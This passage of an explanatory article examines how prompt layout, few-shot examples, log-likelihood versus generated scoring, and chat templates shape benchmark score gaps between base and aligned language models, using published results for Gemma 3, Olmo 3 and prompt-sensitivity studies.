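# Prompt format and chat templates in comparisons of base and aligned language models

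## Base models, aligned models and how each is usually tested

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers build one in two stages. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. Developers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next.

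A base model continues text. Given the first half of a news story, it produces a plausible second half. Given only an exam question, it may produce the answer, or it may produce another question, because on many web pages one exam question follows another.

In the second stage, developers train the base model further on conversations, human preferences between answers, and tasks with checkable solutions. This produces an aligned model, also called an "instruct", "chat" or "post-trained" model, which answers as an assistant, follows instructions, and stops when the answer is finished. In Google DeepMind's open Gemma 3 family, the base versions finish a text with a general end marker, while the aligned versions use a different marker that closes a turn of conversation (Kamath, Ferret and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*).

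The two stages have become less distinct. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose base models were trained on some instruction data and written-out reasoning late in pretraining, to prepare them for the second stage. Such a model still counts as a base model because it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, but its training has already included question-and-answer text.

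### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score on it is usually the percentage it answers correctly. The prompt is the text the model receives. A few-shot prompt includes solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt has none. The prompt's format is everything in it except the question (layout, instructions, solved examples, markers of who is speaking).

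Testers have two main ways to get an answer out of a model. They can let it write a response and have a program or a second model find the final answer. For a multiple-choice question, they can instead use log-likelihood scoring, which means computing the probability that the model gives to each option and taking the most probable option as its answer. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.3 and each of the others 0.1, its answer is B, even though it might well have written something else if left to generate text.

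### One question in two formats

Here is a small arithmetic problem as a few-shot completion prompt, which is plain text for the model to continue:

> Problem: A bus has 40 seats, and 28 passengers have taken one each. How many seats are free?
> Solution: 40 − 28 = 12. The final answer is 12.
>
> Problem: Mina buys 3 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 4 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have?
> Solution: 3 × 6 = 18, and 18 − 4 = 14. The final answer is 14.
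>
> Problem: A baker has 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 12 more. How many rolls does she have now?
> Solution:

And here is the message that carries the same problem in a zero-shot chat prompt:

> Solve the following problem step by step and give the final answer on the last line. A baker has 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 12 more. How many rolls does she have now?

A chat template, the rule that turns a list of messages into one string, adds markers to this message before the aligned model receives it. One marker before the message opens the user's turn, and another after it closes that turn. The string ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. Some testers also add a system prompt, a message placed before the conversation that sets the assistant's role or rules.

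A base model is likely to do well with the completion prompt. The two solved problems make a third solution the obvious continuation and set its format, including the closing sentence that the scoring program looks for. But after writing "The final answer is 21", the model may continue and invent a fourth problem. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for testing base models, handles this by stopping generation at the word "Problem:".

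With the chat prompt, the same base model's output is harder to predict, because the prompt gives it no example to copy and the turn markers may be tokens that rarely or never appeared in its training data. The model may still solve the problem, but it may also add further exercises, or reach 21 in the middle of a paragraph and never write the last line that the instruction asked for. Luan and colleagues describe base models as generally poor at following explicit instructions, and warn that heavy prompting can make matters worse.

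The chat prompt is the familiar format for an aligned model, which writes a few lines of working, gives 21 and ends its turn. It can probably handle the completion prompt too, since it still predicts the next token and the pattern is clear. But it may answer in its own style instead of following the pattern, and then a program that searches for "The final answer is" won't find an answer.

A model that can add and subtract could therefore pass this item in one format and fail it in the other.

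### What developers report

Researchers have given base models solved examples since at least GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on reading comprehension, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) addressed this by further training a 137-billion-parameter model on many tasks phrased as instructions. The paper tested the resulting model, FLAN, only on types of task held out of that training. Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on six of them it also beat few-shot GPT-3 by a large margin. Comparisons of this second kind, between an instruction-trained model without examples and a base model with them, later became normal.

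The table compares the tests used for the base and aligned versions of two 2025 model families, as examples of current practice. The aligned Olmo model is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, MATH contains competition math problems, and BBH contains hard reasoning tasks. HumanEval and MBPP require the model to write short programs, which the tester then runs.

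| Model and benchmark | Test of the base version | Test of the aligned version | Base score | Aligned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | 5 examples; log-likelihood | 0 examples; generated answer | 78.6 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, GSM8K | 8 examples; generated, with reasoning | 0 examples; generated, with reasoning | 82.6 | 95.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MATH | 4 examples; generated, with reasoning | 0 examples; generated answer | 50.0 | 89.0 |
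| Gemma 3 27B, MBPP | 3 examples; generated program | 3 examples; generated program | 65.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, HumanEval | 0 examples; generated program | 0 examples; generated program | 48.8 | 87.8 |
| Olmo 3 32B, MMLU | 5 examples; log-likelihood | Examples not listed; generated, up to 32,768 tokens | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B, MATH | 4 examples; generated, up to 1,024 tokens | Examples not listed; generated, up to 32,768 tokens | 43.8 | 96.2 |
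| Olmo 3 32B, BBH | 3 examples; generated, up to 512 tokens | Examples not listed; generated, up to 32,768 tokens | 77.6 | 88.6 |

The chat template has no column because neither team's protocol tables have one. Kamath and colleagues do set out the turn markers for the aligned Gemma models, and Ettinger and colleagues switched chat templates off when they ran a long-context test suite on base models. At one stage, Ettinger and colleagues also ran the aligned models' benchmarks on base models to forecast how the finished model would perform. They put "Question" before the text and "Answer" after it, and added stop tokens. It is therefore fairly safe to infer, though not certain, that the base models were tested with plain text and the aligned models with a template. Luan and colleagues complain that developers publish benchmark names and results but omit enough of the procedure that outsiders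 have trouble reproducing them.

In the two MMLU rows, both teams switched from five examples and log-likelihood scoring for the base model to a generated answer for the aligned one. The score fell by 1.7 points for Gemma and rose by 10.2 for Olmo. Part of the Olmo rise presumably comes from the chance to reason before answering. The base model's answer is whichever option has the highest probability immediately after the question, while the aligned model is instructed to summarize its reasoning concisely and then name the letter in a fixed closing sentence.

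In the MATH row for Olmo, the aligned version also has a length limit 32 times higher than the base model's. A higher limit would probably do little for a base model without thorough training in long reasoning, but the published figures don't show whether this is true.

The two programming rows are the closest to a like-for-like test because both versions get the same number of solved examples. A difference in that number therefore cannot explain Gemma's gains of 8.8 points on MBPP and 39.0 on HumanEval. The template and the wording of the request could partly explain them, but probably not most of the 39 points, since Kamath and colleagues explicitly targeted coding and mathematics in the second stage of training.

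### Why the two tests differ

Developers test base models mostly to guide pretraining decisions, such as which data to add and which checkpoint to keep. They therefore want to measure what the model has learned, with as little interference as possible from its inability to follow instructions. Solved examples in the prompt show the model what the task is, and with log-likelihood scoring it doesn't have to produce a well-formed answer.

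People will use an aligned model by typing a request and reading the reply, so a test in that form measures what they care about. Ettinger and colleagues give this reason for testing their post-trained models only on generated text, whereas they used multiple-choice scoring during pretraining.

Another reason is technical. Log-likelihood scoring needs the model's probabilities for a given string. According to *Chat Templates*, a guide for the popular open-source benchmarking program lm-evaluation-harness, tasks scored this way work only through interfaces that accept a plain string to complete, not those that take a list of chat messages. A tester who can reach an aligned model only through a chat interface therefore has to score the text it generates.

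The same guide shows that the custom is a choice in other cases. Where a completion interface is available, lm-evaluation-harness can wrap a question in the chat template and still use log-likelihood scoring. It can also keep the few-shot examples, and by default it presents each one as an earlier exchange between user and assistant.

Developers test each version in a way that suits it, and each score is a reasonable measure of what they wanted to know. The difference between the two scores is harder to interpret, because the tests also differ.

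### The score gap

The score gap is the aligned model's score minus the base model's. Readers tend to treat a positive gap as the improvement from the second stage of training. They may attribute a negative gap to an alignment tax, which is any loss of capability that this training causes.

Claims of such losses are common. *UrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark of linguistic competence in Urdu, compared base and aligned Gemma 3 models at four sizes and found that the base versions did significantly better at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. It suggests that instruction training may harm smaller models' grasp of syntax. Kamath and colleagues report a larger drop on RULER, a test of long-context ability. At 128,000 tokens, the 12-billion-parameter model scores 80.7 in its base version and 57.1 in its aligned version. Their protocol table for base models lists RULER as zero-shot, but the table for aligned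 models omits it, so readers cannot check whether the prompt changed along with the weights.

Gemma 3's MMLU drop recurs across sizes, at 1.5 points for 4 billion parameters, 2.6 for 12 billion and 1.7 for 27 billion. But all three comparisons also switch from five examples and log-likelihoods to no examples and generated text. If that switch lowers scores by a point or two, it would do so at every size, and the recurrence would not be evidence that training caused the drop.

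Positive gaps have the same problem. Luan and colleagues tested six Llama models on recent mathematics benchmarks and found that the base versions scored far below their aligned counterparts and close to one another. They attribute this to weak instruction-following, because they think a model acquires more of its knowledge in pretraining than afterwards. That may be right, but the scores would look the same if later training had taught the models a good deal of mathematics.

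Either way, the published score gap has at least two possible causes, and readers can't tell from the scores how much of it is due to format. A format effect of only a few points would turn the Gemma result on MMLU from a loss into a gain.

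## How prompt format enters the score gap

Gemma 3 27B scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU after alignment, but both its weights and the test had changed. To separate the effects of these two changes, a tester also needs to run each model on the other's test, which the usual comparison leaves out.

Some notation helps here. Write S(M, f) for the score of model M under format f. M is either A, the aligned model, or B, the base model it came from. f is either p, the completion prompt, or c, the chat prompt. The usual score gap, D, is then:

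D = S(A,c) − S(B,p)

In comparisons like Gemma's, p and c have to stand for the whole test procedure, scoring included.

### Two ways to split the gap

Suppose a tester also runs the aligned model on the completion prompt and gets S(A,p). Adding this score to D and subtracting it again changes nothing, but it lets the terms pair off:

D = [S(A,p) − S(B,p)] + [S(A,c) − S(A,p)]

The first bracket is the gap between the two models when both get the completion prompt. The second is the format effect, the change in the aligned model's score when the chat prompt replaces the completion prompt.

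The tester could instead run the base model on the chat prompt, and add and subtract S(B,c):

D = [S(A,c) − S(B,c)] + [S(B,c) − S(B,p)]

Now the first bracket compares the models under the chat prompt, and what remains is the format effect on the base model.

Here is an invented example, with scores in percent:

| | Completion prompt | Chat prompt | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62 | 48 | −14 |
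| Aligned model | 55 | 66 | +11 |
| Aligned minus base | −7 | +18 | |

The usual gap is 66 − 62, or +4 points, and it combines the effects of training and prompt format. If we measure the effect of training with completion prompts, training lowers the score by 7 points, and switching the aligned model to the chat format raises it by 11. If we measure it with chat prompts, training raises the score by 18 points, but switching the base model to the chat format lowers it by 14. Both splits correctly add up to +4, but someone who saw the scores for only one format would report the effect of training as either −7 or +18.

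Those two gaps differ by 25 points. Statisticians call this difference the interaction between model and format:

I = [S(A,c) − S(B,c)] − [S(A,p) − S(B,p)]

With the terms rearranged, the interaction is also the difference between the two format effects, 11 − (−14) = 25. It is therefore large when the chat prompt changes the two models' scores by very different amounts.

If there were no interaction, removing the effect of format would be easy. Suppose the chat prompt had also raised the base model's score by 11 points, from 62 to 73. The aligned model would then trail by 7 points under either prompt. The usual gap would still be +4, but subtracting the shared format effect of 11 would give −7, which could reasonably be called the gap with format removed.

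With an interaction of 25 points, no single number describes the gap under both prompts. Averaging −7 and +18 gives +5.5, but that is the expected gap when one of the two prompts is picked at random, with equal probability, and given to both models. The average is no closer to the truth than either gap.

Changing the scale can't remove this interaction either. The base model is ahead under one prompt and behind under the other, and any scale that keeps higher scores above lower ones preserves that reversal. Some other interactions do disappear on a different scale, because they are by-products of measuring in percentage points, where a rise from 50 to 55 may not mean the same as a rise from 90 to 95.

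### What each gap is good for

The three gaps answer different questions, so the right one depends on what the reader wants to know.

The usual gap, +4, is the difference in scores when each model is prompted in the format that suits it. It is the right number for someone deciding whether to switch from the base model with solved examples to the aligned model with ordinary requests. They would change the model and the prompt together, so it doesn't matter which of them produced the gain.

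The gap under the completion prompt, −7, is relevant to someone who has a working completion prompt and wants to switch to the aligned model without rewriting the prompt. People who claim an alignment tax would probably cite this number too. But it can overstate the loss of ability, because an aligned model can lose points on this prompt for correct answers that the scoring program doesn't recognize.

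The gap under the chat prompt, +18, measures how much the further training helps someone who can only send chat messages. Much of that benefit may come from learning the chat format. Training that only taught the model to stop after its answer could produce a large positive gap.

The first split applies to Gemma's gap of −1.7 on MMLU. If the change of test lowers the aligned model's score by 3 points, the gap on the base model's test is −1.7 + 3, or +1.3. If the change raises it by 3 points, the gap is −4.7. Finding out which is right requires measuring S(A,p).

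Filling in the missing cells takes only two more test runs, but there are many possible completion prompts. A tester can write "Question:" or "QUESTION -", and separate the examples with one line break or two. In 2023, researchers found that such choices moved some scores by tens of points.

### FormatSpread

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built a program called FormatSpread to measure how much a score changes with the layout of a plain-text prompt when the words stay the same.

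FormatSpread begins with a grammar of layouts. A prompt consists of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. The fields are joined by a connector such as a line break or a comma. If the question has options, they also have a numbering style (A, 1 or I) and a wrapper, as in "(A)" or "[A]". FormatSpread can change any of these pieces and the capitals in the labels, but not the wording. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" may become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …". A few extra rules exclude layouts that nobody would write, such as a line break after every label but none between the fields.

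Each layout applies to both the solved examples and the test question. If the layout relabels options A and B as I and II, the program updates any mention of them in the instruction. The examples and their order stay fixed within each task, so they can't cause a change in the score.

The result for each task is the spread, which is the score of the best layout minus the score of the worst.

Running hundreds of layouts on every question would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread searches for only the most and least accurate ones. For each layout, it keeps a probability distribution over the layout's true accuracy, initially centred on the accuracy of the task's original layout. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution and tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. It then updates that layout's distribution with the number of right and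 wrong answers. It therefore tests promising layouts more and soon stops testing poor ones. It uses half its testing budget to find the best layout and the other half to find the worst, picking the lowest draw instead of the highest.

The method, Thompson sampling, saves a good deal of computation. With 320 layouts and a budget of 51,200 answers, its estimate came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the same budget was divided equally among the layouts.

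Sclar and colleagues applied it to 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with human-written instructions. The model chose among options in 19 tasks and classified a text in the other 34. They tested Meta's LLaMA-2 at three sizes (apparently the base versions), Falcon-7B in its base and instruction-trained versions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

With just ten random layouts per task and one or five solved examples, the median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction training didn't eliminate the spread. When the team searched 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. These two figures aren't closely comparable, because the team ranked the options by probability for LLaMA-2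 but matched generated text for GPT-3.5, whose probabilities they couldn't see.

In one task, the model sorts passages into four types of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% with "passage:" and "answer:" as labels, and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the colons must have systematically shifted probability towards wrong answers. But when the team scored the same task by matching generated text, accuracy was higher with the colons (61.2%) than without them (33.2%), so these results don't show that colons are good or bad in general.

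Most changes had a much smaller effect. Changing a single piece of a layout moved accuracy by 5 points or more in 11% of cases under probability ranking and in 24% under text matching. Part of the 24% comes from models that gave no valid answer. For the two Falcon models, accuracy under text matching correlated strongly with the share of valid answers (0.93 to 0.96).

The team also found no rules that a tester could follow. Separators and numbering styles had the most influence individually, while capitalization had almost none that carried over from one layout to the next. In sequences of three layouts, each one change away from the last, accuracy rose or fell steadily about a third of the time, the same rate that random ordering would produce.

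### Base and aligned models under the same layouts

A layout effect does not change the score gap if it is the same for the base and the aligned model. For example, if double line breaks lowered both models' scores by 5 points, the gap would stay the same.

Sclar and colleagues compared Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct, the aligned model made from it. They took pairs of layouts and checked whether the one that was worse for the base model was also worse for the aligned one. It was in 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The base model's results are therefore a poor guide to which layout suits its aligned version. This is another interaction between model and format, and it appears even without a chat template.

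Prompt layout can also change which model scores higher. When only the layout changed, the ranking of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B reversed by at least 2 points in about 14% of cases. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so two testers who each used a single layout could have reached opposite conclusions about which model was better.

These results show that layout can matter a great deal, but not whether it still does in newer models. They come from one pair of small Falcon models and a handful of others, all from 2023 or earlier, and the tasks are mostly unusual classification problems rather than the benchmarks that developers report.

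### Newer models

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break, and put the whole prompt in the user message for each aligned model. On MMLU, the scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. On a test of common-sense questions, the gap was larger for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (40 points) than for the 8-billion one (29.1).

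GPT-4o's MMLU score ranged from 33.0% with a question mark as the separator to 78.6% with an at sign, a spread of 45.6 points. The mean over all 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The best separator was about one standard deviation above the mean, and the worst was about four below it. A few bad separators produce most of the spread, and a tester is unlikely to choose a question mark. The line break, which most people would use, was among the best choices. Su and colleagues also found that naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points, so the model evidently still had the knowledge it needed.

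*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, finds smaller effects from format. It tests how models react to several kinds of change that leave a question's meaning intact. The one closest to pure layout is padding, which adds extra spaces, quotation marks, line breaks and other special characters at the beginning and end of the prompt. The table gives the score difference between the best and worst padding, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks without solved examples.

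| Model | Range across paddings, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 |

Romanou and colleagues describe frontier models as sensitive in similar ways to smaller open ones. This seems fair for typos and other damage to words, which lower GPT-5's score by 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5, about as much as they lower the open models' scores. The similarity doesn't seem to hold for padding, which changes the two commercial models' scores by a few points at most. Part of GPT-5's range may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers ran each test once. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen's score changes more than twice as much as the 4-billion one's.

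Other format effects measured on recent models are also small. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), Gemma 3's accuracy on questions about images stayed between 76.6% and 78.1% across 16 combinations of label style and punctuation. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares five ways of marking off segments of a text, which is a similar kind of change, though not an ordinary test layout. The choice changed average accuracy over 15 tasks by 2.6 points for Gemma-4-31B and 3.7 for Qwen-3.6-27B.

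A shift of a few points can still change which model wins. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 aligned models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in different layouts. Gemma-4-31B beat Qwen3-14B when letters labelled the options, but Qwen3-14B won when digits replaced the letters and the question stem stayed the same. The reversal occurred under all six option orders that Parupudi tried, so it is unlikely to be luck.

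It is less clear how the digits affected Gemma, because Parupudi recorded whether each answer was correct without separating wrong answers from those the program failed to read. In the image study, moving from capital letters to numbers changed Gemma 3's score by less than a point, and nearly all the answers were readable. That study used an older model and a different kind of question, but its result suggests checking for unreadable answers before concluding that a Gemma model reasons worse when options are numbered instead of lettered.

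### How much of this is scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring method. They tested seven aligned models under 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and layout. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates under log-likelihood scoring. When the model wrote out its answers and a second model judged them, it fell to half a point.

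This strong result fits the stereotype task, where a change of scoring reversed the effect of the colons. Some answers still changed with the template, however. Human annotators checked 50 of the ARC questions and found that correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 86% of them. Correctness varied on the other 14%, but gains and losses largely cancelled out in the total. On GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, correctness was the same under every template for only 52% of the questions.

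Scoring doesn't explain all the effects of prompt format either. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compares different wrappers around the same task and finds that some raise accuracy even where a program can already read nearly all the answers. The most successful wrapper was best in only 12 of 28 combinations of model and task. Prompt length is an unlikely explanation, because the study padded the prompts to similar lengths, and its measure of sensitivity was almost unchanged when the analysis was restricted to closely matched prompts (0.394 against 0.391).

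If log-likelihood scores are the ones that vary with layout, as the work of Hua and colleagues suggests, then S(B,p) is the less stable of the two scores in the usual gap D on multiple-choice tests like MMLU. But Hua and colleagues tested only aligned models, as did Su and colleagues and Parupudi. An aligned model may react badly to log-likelihood scoring because it has learned to write its answers out. For base models, the main evidence is still the 2023 figures for LLaMA-2 and Falcon.

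### Layout effects against sampling error

Every benchmark score also has an ordinary sampling error, because the questions are a sample of those that the developers might have asked. For a model with accuracy a on N questions, the standard error is

SE = √(a(1 − a) / N)

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses HumanEval, which has 164 problems, as an example. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 4 points. If one treats two models' scores as independent, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. But the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so a question-by-question comparison is more precise. Wang measured this over a very large number of model pairs and found, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For HumanEval, this lowers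 the threshold to 8 points.

The rule is handy because it uses only a published accuracy and the number of questions. The last two rows below apply it to other test sizes.

| Test | Accuracy | Standard error, in points | Significant difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 164 problems | 50% | 3.9 | 8 |
| A FormatSpread task, 1,000 questions | 50% | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| MMLU, about 14,000 questions | 77% | 0.36 | 0.7 |

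A spread of 7.5 points isn't directly comparable to a standard error of 1.6, because the spread is the distance between two extremes and can only grow with more layouts. Ten random draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, so a spread of 7.5 over ten layouts corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4. Sclar and colleagues also estimated the standard deviation directly, using 500 layouts on each of 30 tasks, and got a median of about 4 points for LLaMA-2-7B. They used only 250 questions per layout, so some of this variation is probably sampling noise too.

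Even on this fairer basis, the typical layout effect for those older models was larger than the sampling error on 1,000 questions. It would be several times the sampling error on a benchmark the size of MMLU. For the best recent models, the layout effect is closer to the sampling error. A range of 1.6 or 3.3 points would be indistinguishable from sampling error on HumanEval, but it is well above the 0.7 points detectable on MMLU.

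Quadrupling the number of questions halves the sampling error but does not change the effect of having chosen one layout. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly distinguishes variation between equivalent prompts, which shrinks if the tester averages over several of them, from the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method, which needs a comparison across whole test designs. It counts prompts as equivalent only if they share the same answer format and scoring mode. The two MMLU tests of Gemma 3 were not variants of one test by that definition, and averaging over layouts within each would not remove the difference between them.

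Layout error affects all four scores in the invented table. Suppose that changing the layout gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points, independently of the others. The gap between two scores then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, and the interaction, which combines four scores, has a standard deviation of 8 points. The interaction of 25 points would still be about three standard deviations from zero. The 7-point loss under the completion prompt would be little more than one, and might well disappear with a different layout. If the standard deviation were 1 point per score, which may be more realistic for the strongest recent models, the same loss would be about five standard deviations from zero. Using one layout for both models would help if they reacted to it alike, but the Falcon result suggests that they often don't.

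Gemma's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU is more than twice what sampling error would explain, but only about a third of the range that padding alone produced in Qwen 3 32B, an open model of similar size. The loss is therefore probably real for the two tests that Google DeepMind ran, but another ordinary prompt layout might have produced a gain.

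## What the chat template and system prompt do to an aligned model's score

A chat template adds markers that an aligned model saw around almost every conversation in its later training, whereas changing a separator or adding padding rearranges ordinary text. Applying the template can change such a model's score by tens of points, and published results differ on whether the score rises or falls. The template raised one model's score by 39 points in one experiment and lowered a different model's score by 39 points in another.

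### The parts of a template

*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025), a study of reasoning models, prints the template used for Alibaba's Qwen models. The string begins with a marker that opens a turn, the word "system", a line break, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a marker that closes the turn. The user's turn has the same form, with the word "user" and the question, such as the one about the baker's 24 rolls. The string ends with another opening marker, the word "assistant" and a line break. The markers are special tokens, so each is a single entry in the model's vocabulary rather than a run of ordinary characters.

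Some templates, including DeepSeek-R1's but not Qwen's, also begin with a start token, which only marks where the text begins. Including it seems to matter little as long as training and testing either both use it or both omit it. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) pretrained models with and without the token. The longer-trained pair scored 59.1% and 59.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and 74.2% and 74.1% on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks.

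Removing the start token badly hurts the performance of a model trained with it, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). Attention weights set how much each earlier token influences the current one, and they must add up to one. A part of the network with nothing useful to look up therefore puts most of its weight on the first token, where it does little harm. A model that always saw a start token in training relies on that token to take this weight.

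It is easy to add the start token twice by mistake, because some templates write it into the string and the tokenizer, which splits the string into tokens, then adds another. A doubled start token is probably less harmful than a missing one, because the first position still holds the token the model depends on.

The role header in a chat template names the speaker. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), which proposes a way to abandon bad outputs early, lists the templates of five model families, all different. Llama 3 uses header markers, and Mistral puts the user's message inside bracketed instruction tags. DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses only the words "User:" and "Assistant:", so its chat prompt is little more than a completion prompt with two labels.

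If a tester uses Qwen's markers with a Llama model, Llama's tokenizer has no entries for them and splits them into punctuation and letters. The model then receives a question surrounded by odd characters, without a familiar marker to show who is speaking. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many testers use to load models, once made this kind of mistake easy by supplying a default template to any model that came without one. According to a reply in the forum thread *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*, this caused various problems, and users now have to set a template themselves.

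The end-of-turn token closes the user's message in the prompt, and if it is missing, the model may continue writing the question. The model also generates this token to end its answer. A testing program stops generation when a token on its list appears, but a list for base Gemma 3 models may lack the end-of-turn token. The aligned model then continues to the length limit, and a scoring program that takes the last number in the output may pick up one unrelated to the answer.

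The marker that opens the model's turn is easy to forget, because many programs add it only on request. Without it, the most probable next token is the marker itself. When the model generates its answer as text, it may write the missing marker and then answer normally. It can't do this under log-likelihood scoring, because the program compares the probabilities of the option letters at a point where a letter hardly ever comes next.

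The parts of a chat template don't contribute equally, and their effects are hard to separate. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed them in stages and measured the safety of its models' replies. Removing the start and end tokens hurt safety especially badly, the effect of removing role tags varied by model, and no single part explained the whole loss.

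### Spaces, default text and prefilled answers

Most tokenizers treat a word with a leading space as a different token from the same word without one. The natural next token is "B" with a leading space after a plain prompt that ends in "Answer:", but "B" without the space after the marker that opens the model's turn. lm-evaluation-harness therefore changes its delimiter, the text between prompt and answer, from a space to nothing when a tester applies a chat template.

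Suppose log-likelihood scoring kept the space before each answer letter, but the model gave 95% of its probability to the four letters without a space. The scoring would then compare the four versions with a space, which share at most the remaining 5%. The most probable of these may well be a different letter from the most probable one without a space.

In the same documentation's example, the template also leaves the cue "Answer:" at the end of the user's message and puts the answer in the model's turn. In a plain prompt, the answer comes immediately after the cue, and a single word is the obvious continuation. With the template, the model begins a new reply, which aligned models often start with an explanation.

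Some templates insert a system prompt even when the user provides none. Llama's default template adds two lines, which give the model's knowledge cutoff date and a current date. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) removed both lines to make its comparison between models fair. If such lines are left in, "no system prompt" means different text for different models, and the prompt also changes daily if the template fills in the real date. Other templates have no place for a system prompt, so for those models the same study put its instructions in the user's message.

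A tester can also prefill the answer by writing its first words for the model. lm-evaluation-harness has a setting for this, with "The answer is: " as its example. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, measured the effect of prefilling on six models. They gave the models 10,000 maths problems in the models' own templates, asked for the final answer in a LaTeX box with no explanation, and cut each reply off after 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B left out the box in 91.2% of its replies and scored 5.1%. With prefilling, every reply had a box and the score rose to 31.6%. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 31.2% to 48.8%. The two Qwen2.5 models, which nearly always wrote the box anyway, gained nothing.

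Prefilling brings a chat prompt closer to a completion prompt, because the model continues a sentence that someone else began. The model's turn has to stay open for this to work. If the program treats the prefilled words as a finished message, it adds an end-of-turn token after them, and the model starts a new reply instead of continuing the sentence.

### The switch for thinking

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they reply, and their templates mark where it begins and ends. The templates that *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* prints for DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron models put the opening marker at the end of the prompt, so that the model has to start by thinking. The output then contains only the closing marker. A program that removes the thinking by searching for a matched pair of markers will leave it all in, and may extract an abandoned guess as the answer.

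A template can turn thinking off by starting the reply with an empty thinking section, but this doesn't guarantee a short answer. Westerhoff and colleagues turned thinking off for both Qwen3 models, and Qwen3-32B still often began to reason in ordinary prose.

The exact spelling of the thinking markers usually has little effect on the score. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning models, tested its OpenThinker-7B model with the original markers and with the simpler ones from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 84.4% with the original markers and 83.8% with the simpler ones. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 42.9% and 43.9%. The project describes the results as roughly equivalent, but that seems too generous for LiveCodeBench, a programming test where the model scored 41.8% with the original markers and 33.6% with the simpler ones.

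*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tried three prompts on a DeepSeek-R1 model, one of which asked for thinking in the official format. Accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions stayed between 38% and 44%. With so few questions, the standard error is about 5 points, so this is a weak null result. All three scores were far below the published ones, which the paper attributes to always taking the most probable token instead of sampling. Whatever lowered the scores may also have hidden an effect of the prompt.

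### Scores with and without the template

The clearest evidence that templates help comes from *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (Towards Data Science, early 2024), in which Furman ran seven chat models on IFEval with and without their templates. IFEval has 541 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a length of 450 to 500 words or a ban on commas. The score was an average of four measures, which differ in strictness and in whether they count single instructions or whole requests.

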